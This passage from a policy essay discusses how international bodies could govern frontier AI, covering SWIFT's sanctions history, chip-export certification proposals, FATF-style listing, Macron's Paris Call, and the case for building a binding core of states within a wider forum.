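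In this case SWIFT was obeying the law, but its later decisions suggest that a narrow purpose may not keep politics out. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran. Two years later the United States withdrew from that agreement and threatened to punish companies that served the listed banks. The EU opposed the American sanctions and told European companies not to comply. SWIFT suspended some of the Iranian banks anyway. It called this regrettable and said it was protecting the wider financial system.

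SWIFT's task never changed during the dispute over Iran, and most of the world's banks kept using it throughout. Its members could exchange payment messages without taking sides, which is a fair argument for purpose-bound bodies. But SWIFT's success at this narrow task also made disconnection worth demanding. The United States would have had little reason to threaten SWIFT if it had had only fifty users.

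The Universal Postal Union has escaped most of this pressure, probably because it sets rules and leaves the delivery of letters to national post offices. Nobody can cut off a country's mail by giving an order to the Union's headquarters. If an AI body owns a computing cluster or a model that its members need, it gains some of an employer's authority over them, but any government with enough power over the body can use that authority for its own ends.

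They can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by placing equipment in several countries and by getting immunity from the host state's orders in a treaty. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, has such immunities. It still suspended Russia's central bank in March 2022, though it made that decision itself. A founding agreement could also specify who may disconnect a member, for what reasons and by what majority, so that members know the danger before they depend on the service.

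Without such rules, the threat of disconnection alone may drive members away. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians proposed cutting the country off from SWIFT.

### Whether companies govern

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states in power, and that they set the rules under which people live and trade in the digital world. Frontier AI strengthens this argument in one respect, because developers decide who gets a capability that matters to national security. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to a closed group, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*. Voters had no part in that decision, even though deciding who first gets a model that is unusually good at finding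 software vulnerabilities also means deciding whose computers will be safer.

The best evidence against Bremmer's view came in June, when users worldwide lost access to both of Anthropic's leading models because of one letter from one department. Companies also depend on states in less dramatic ways. They need electricity, chips that only a few factories can make, permission to sell, and courts to enforce their contracts, which, as Durkheim argued, always rest on rules that the parties did not write. States know this. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* refers to the "physical backbone" of AI, from critical minerals and energy to chipmaking, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to securing much the same supply chain.

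OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the US government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. This description is accurate, although OpenAI had a reason to flatter the federal government because it was arguing for federal rules.

The reply to Bremmer applies to some states much more than to others. The United States can shut down an American model, and the Netherlands can withhold the machines that print advanced chips. Barbados can do neither, and it may not matter much to its people whether a careless decision came from a company or from the government that failed to stop it.

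Even a powerful state may find that halting a model has too many side effects to do often. The American order shut out Americans, angered customers and, according to critics, gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Commerce could turn a model off, but it relied on companies to know when it should. The government had reportedly learned of the problem from Amazon, and it needed Anthropic's help to resolve it. Testers employed by an international body, with a legal right to examine models, could give governments independent advice on when to halt one. Even then, only the company's home state could impose a worldwide halt, and it might decide not to.

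## Influencing outsiders and admitting them later

A government that refuses to halt a dangerous model at home may still want to sell the model abroad and buy the chips that run it. Countries that have formed a body without that government can't give it orders, but they can make trade depend on its conduct and offer to admit it later.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. It would cover all AI except what governments build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. The plan works like this:

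1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating AI. The IAIO's board includes technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without frontier developers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. The IAIO audits the state. If the state's rules and regulator meet the standards, the whole jurisdiction gets a certificate.
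4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They may also stop selling specialised chips and similar inputs to uncertified states.
6. After a transition period, a state must have these trade rules in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of boycotts, which is that each member would like to keep trading while the others bear the cost. Under this plan, a member that did so would lose its certificate and its access to the others' markets. But the others might not be willing to enforce that against a large member.

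Frontier states get some protection for their companies' secrets, because foreign inspectors do not have to enter the laboratories. The drawback is that the IAIO relies on a regulator for information about each company, and the regulator may want to protect the company. A state with too few inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, as a service.

This approach has worked in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign countries on how well they supervise their airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico's airlines badly needed the American market, so the country changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023.

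Whether an uncertified state would seek certification depends on how much it sells to certified states. Suppose it exports $20 billion of AI-dependent goods a year, and certification would cost it $3 billion a year. If certified states buy 10 percent of those exports, their ban costs the state $2 billion a year, so it stays out. If they buy 40 percent, the ban costs the state $8 billion a year, so it joins, which makes the certified market larger for the next state. Barrett found that a larger agreement needs a larger penalty to hold its members, and here the penalty grows with membership.

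If the United States stayed out, certified states would have to ban goods made with most of the world's leading models, and they would probably drop the ban before the United States joined.

Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a shirt's designer had used an uncertified model. The members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced a similar problem. They banned imports of ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members, and planned to consider banning products made with those chemicals but no longer containing them. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. AI leaves even less trace in a finished product, so the import rule would work best for AI services that customers buy directly.

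### Withholding chips

Customs officers can at least see chips, whose import Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would restrict. A state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified the state's regulation of frontier developers. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of safety institutes. Members would first give every advanced chip an identity number and register its owner. They would then track chips from factory to data centre, with random audits, and later build features such as location tracking into the chips.

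Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement. He concedes that it would matter much less if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power, or on chips spread across many sites.

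Under Belfield's plan, China could in principle get controls on chip sales lifted by regulating its companies better, which it cannot do under the present American controls. That possibility gives an outsider a reason to change its conduct, whereas an unconditional ban encourages it to build its own chips, as China is doing. But the United States also restricts chip sales because the chips help China's armed forces, and certifying China's civilian regulation would not remove that concern.

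### What the money-laundering lists changed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the IAIO, has much more experience with outsiders. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, most of them through regional bodies. Officials from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work. If a country has serious gaps, the FATF agrees a plan with it to fix them and puts the country on a public "grey list" until a visiting team confirms the fixes. The FATF also keeps a separate blacklist, which has included Iran and North Korea, and tells governments to take stronger precautions with the countries on it.

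The FATF cannot fine anyone. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which look more closely at payments to listed countries or stop handling them. Banks have good reason to be cautious, since HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that had let drug cartels launder money.

Listing seems to change laws. In a 2019 article, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing led countries to make financing terrorism a crime sooner, and she attributed much of the effect to banks and investors.

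A law may have little effect on what people do, so Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested conduct for *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. International standards required the firms to identify the owner. Firms in tax havens, several of which the FATF had listed in 2000, did so more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Outside pressure had probably worked on small places that depended on foreign banks. In 2016 the FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership, but the FATF did not list it.

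Estimates of the cost vary. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. An earlier study of SWIFT payment data, by Matthew Collin and colleagues, found a smaller effect: listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, and the number they sent did not change. Both studies had the difficult task of separating the effect of listing from that of the problems that led to it. Whatever their size, the losses fall on importers and families receiving money from abroad as well as on launderers.

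In October 2024 the FATF changed its procedure to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and to give the least developed countries more time to fix problems before listing them. An AI body could go further and list only countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres. Sierra Leone, where nobody builds frontier models, would then not face higher software prices for lacking an office to test them.

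An AI list would also need companies to act on it, as the banks do. Cloud companies and insurers might avoid a listed country if their regulators could fine them for ignoring the list. Without that threat, they might keep serving the country.

### Signing the Paris Call before entering a market

President Macron has suggested a simpler condition, aimed at companies. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, came out of a meeting he held on 9 November 2026. (The Paris Call of 2018, on cyberspace, is a different text.) In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a "structured framework for cooperation" with three parts, which the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises:

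- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, drawing on the institutes' network.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a new mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

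*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The ten signatory companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part in the meeting, which may explain why the Dutch government counted nine heads of state or government.

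Two weeks later, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. According to dpa-AFX, he argued that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the Call's principles.

Google could probably meet that condition easily, because the text sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks force, and Libnanews noted that the Élysée had announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. A company could sign, enter the market and then publish an evaluation from which outsiders would learn very little. To prevent this, somebody would need the authority to decide that a signatory had broken its promise. The European Commission has such authority under the AI Act, but only over that law's duties, not the Call's. France could not easily impose the condition alone, because it shares a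 single market with the rest of the EU.

The open invitation has nonetheless brought in Bahrain, a monarchy with no elected government, which a test of democratic values would exclude. Bahrain was among the first to sign in November. In June, Macron had called on democratic countries to unite against authoritarian regimes' use of AI, as cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel* reported.

G7 leaders have also considered offering access as a reward. After Washington ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign users, they discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Published security requirements would give outsiders a reason to become more careful, whereas choosing partners by friendship would only reward allies of the United States.

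| Scheme | Who must satisfy it | What the outsider stands to lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | The state and its regulator | Sales to certified states, and perhaps chips | Hard to trace AI in goods |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The state and its regulator | Advanced chips | States can build their own chips |
| FATF lists | The state, in law and practice | Bank services and investment | Hits poor states hard and spares powerful ones |
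| Paris Call as a market condition | The company | Sales in the signatories' markets | Signing is easy and nobody judges compliance |

### Why it may help to begin with the committed

All these schemes can start with a few states. Trager and colleagues recommend trying to form a small group while holding talks with all states, partly because reluctant states may be easier to bargain with if the others can go ahead without them.

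George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more general case for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). States differ in how much cooperation they want. If they all write the rules together, the ambitious states must weaken their plans to keep the reluctant ones in. If the ambitious states begin alone, they can write the rules they want, and each later applicant must decide whether to accept them. Members can also wait to admit an applicant until its preferences have moved closer to theirs. Downs and colleagues concluded that admitting states in this order produces deeper cooperation than including everyone from the start.

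In an invented example, three states discuss how many days outsiders should have to test a frontier model before its release. State A wants 90 days, B wants 60 and C wants 20. Each state prefers rules closer to the number it wants, and without an agreement nobody has to allow any testing. The rule can change only by unanimous vote.

If A, B and C start together, C will accept at most 40 days, because 40 is as far from its preferred 20 as zero is. A and B can't raise the number later, since every increase makes C worse off.

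If A and B start alone, they might settle on 75 days. Joining would then put C 55 days from the rule it wants, compared with 20 days if it stays out. C will join only if membership offers something that makes up for the extra 35 days, such as access to the members' markets. After joining, it can't lower the 75-day figure, because A and B can veto any change.

| | Days of testing in A | In B | In C |
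|---|---|---|---|
| All three start together | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B start; C stays out | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C joins later; changes need unanimity | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C joins later; changes need a majority | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the last row, B and C outvote A and reduce the period to 60 days, which B had wanted from the start. A therefore has good reason to settle the voting rule before admitting C.

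The second row is dangerous if C has a careless frontier developer. When everyone's safety depends on the least careful state, 40 days everywhere is better than 75 days in two countries and none in the third. If C has no such developer, the founders lose little by letting C join later.

The argument also depends on all members following one rule. Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, showed in 2004 that breadth need not reduce depth if members can take on different obligations. A could promise 90 days of testing, B 60 and C 20 in the same treaty. That gives more testing in total than 40 days each. But it would not suit members wanting to accept one another's test results, since A would doubt a result that C had produced in 20 days.

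### What happened to latecomers

States that join late have to accept rules they did not write. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the looser General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old agreement. Developing countries that wanted to keep their guaranteed access to those markets had to accept the whole new package, including patent rules that many had opposed. China joined after 15 years of talks, which began under GATT. It had to accept that, for 12 years, other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods on easier terms than they could use against any other member.

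India and China did better with the Montreal Protocol. They refused to join at first because rich countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer and the substitutes were expensive. Their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone much of what the members achieved, so in 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Bargaining power seems to have mattered more than the date of entry. A country without frontier developers would have little bargaining power and would need protection in the founding text, such as the ten-year delay that the protocol already gave to developing countries with low consumption.

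Founders may also block later applicants. The WTO normally admits members by consensus, so one government can hold up an application for reasons unrelated to trade rules. Georgia delayed Russia's entry until 2011 in a dispute over border controls, and the United States kept the WTO from considering Iran's application until 2005. Most applicants eventually got in, and membership grew from GATT's 23 founders to more than 160 in the WTO. The Montreal Protocol let states join by ratifying it, without a vote, and every UN member has now done so.

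Existing members should find it harder to deny an applicant a certificate than to block it in a consensus vote, provided that assessors award certificates against published standards. But because chips are in short supply, the members of a chip agreement have a selfish reason to find fault with applicants. Founders could reduce this temptation by requiring assessors to answer within a fixed time and letting a rejected state appeal to someone outside the group.

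Exclusion may also produce a rival. Britain left the talks that led to the European Economic Community and in 1960 founded a looser trade association, EFTA, with six other countries. A year later it applied to join the Community because its companies wanted the larger market. France vetoed British membership twice, and Britain joined in 1973, along with Denmark. EFTA still has four members, most of them closely tied to the EU's market. Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, lasted until 1991 because it depended on a great power that did not want to follow Western trade rules.

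China is in a stronger position than Britain was, and it already has a rival body in WAICO. Excluding China from another body would give it more reason to invest in WAICO. Smaller WAICO members might behave more like the EFTA countries and join both bodies if the second offered them something useful, so its founders should not make leaving WAICO a condition of entry.

### A binding core inside a wider forum

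Founders can give reluctant states a place without letting them weaken the rules. In a layered design, a core group accepts binding duties while a wider forum includes everyone. The 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone provided such a forum for the later Montreal Protocol, which contained the binding duties. Adan and colleagues' tiers for the institutes' network are a modest version of this design, without binding duties.

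A core group of WTO members can keep the benefits of an agreement to itself or extend them to all members. Under the Government Procurement Agreement, participants open public contracts only to one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, participants abolished tariffs on computers and similar goods for all WTO members, including those that had promised nothing in return. To limit free riding, they waited to begin until participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in those goods. An AI core could likewise delay its most burdensome duties until it included the states where nearly all frontier training takes place. However, the United States could then prevent those duties from taking effect by staying out.

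A wider forum may be taking shape. WAM reports that the UN-supported network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres in five regions, and Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Neither would need access to dangerous test results to do its work.

If capable members run the tests and a broader council decides how much risk is acceptable, founders could divide other decisions between the core and the forum in the same way.

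| Decision | Who should take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out sensitive tests, and who sees the details | Technical staff of the core | A leak could help attackers |
| Which duties bind the states with frontier developers | Core states | Only they can make the developers comply |
| How to respond to an escaped model | The home state and the core | They may have only hours |
| What risk is acceptable in a released model | A council elected by the wider forum, with seats for both kinds of state | People everywhere bear the risk |
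| What counts as a reportable incident | The wider forum, from the core's draft | Every country may have to report one |
| Whether a state may enter the core | Independent assessors, with appeal to the council | Existing members may gain by refusing |

The council is the hardest part for frontier states to accept. A majority could set a limit so strict that these states leave, or so loose that it protects nobody. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make extreme limits less likely, and the treaty could let core states adopt stricter limits than the council's but never looser ones. Core states would have to publish and follow their own limit until the council agrees on its first one, because otherwise a deadlock would leave developers with no limit.

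Some governments will prefer to stay in the outer layer indefinitely, which is harmless if their countries only use AI. But if a company in one of these countries starts to build frontier models, its government should have to join the core or lose access to the members' chips. This would be easier to defend as a general rule if the treaty spelled it out before anyone knew which country it would affect.
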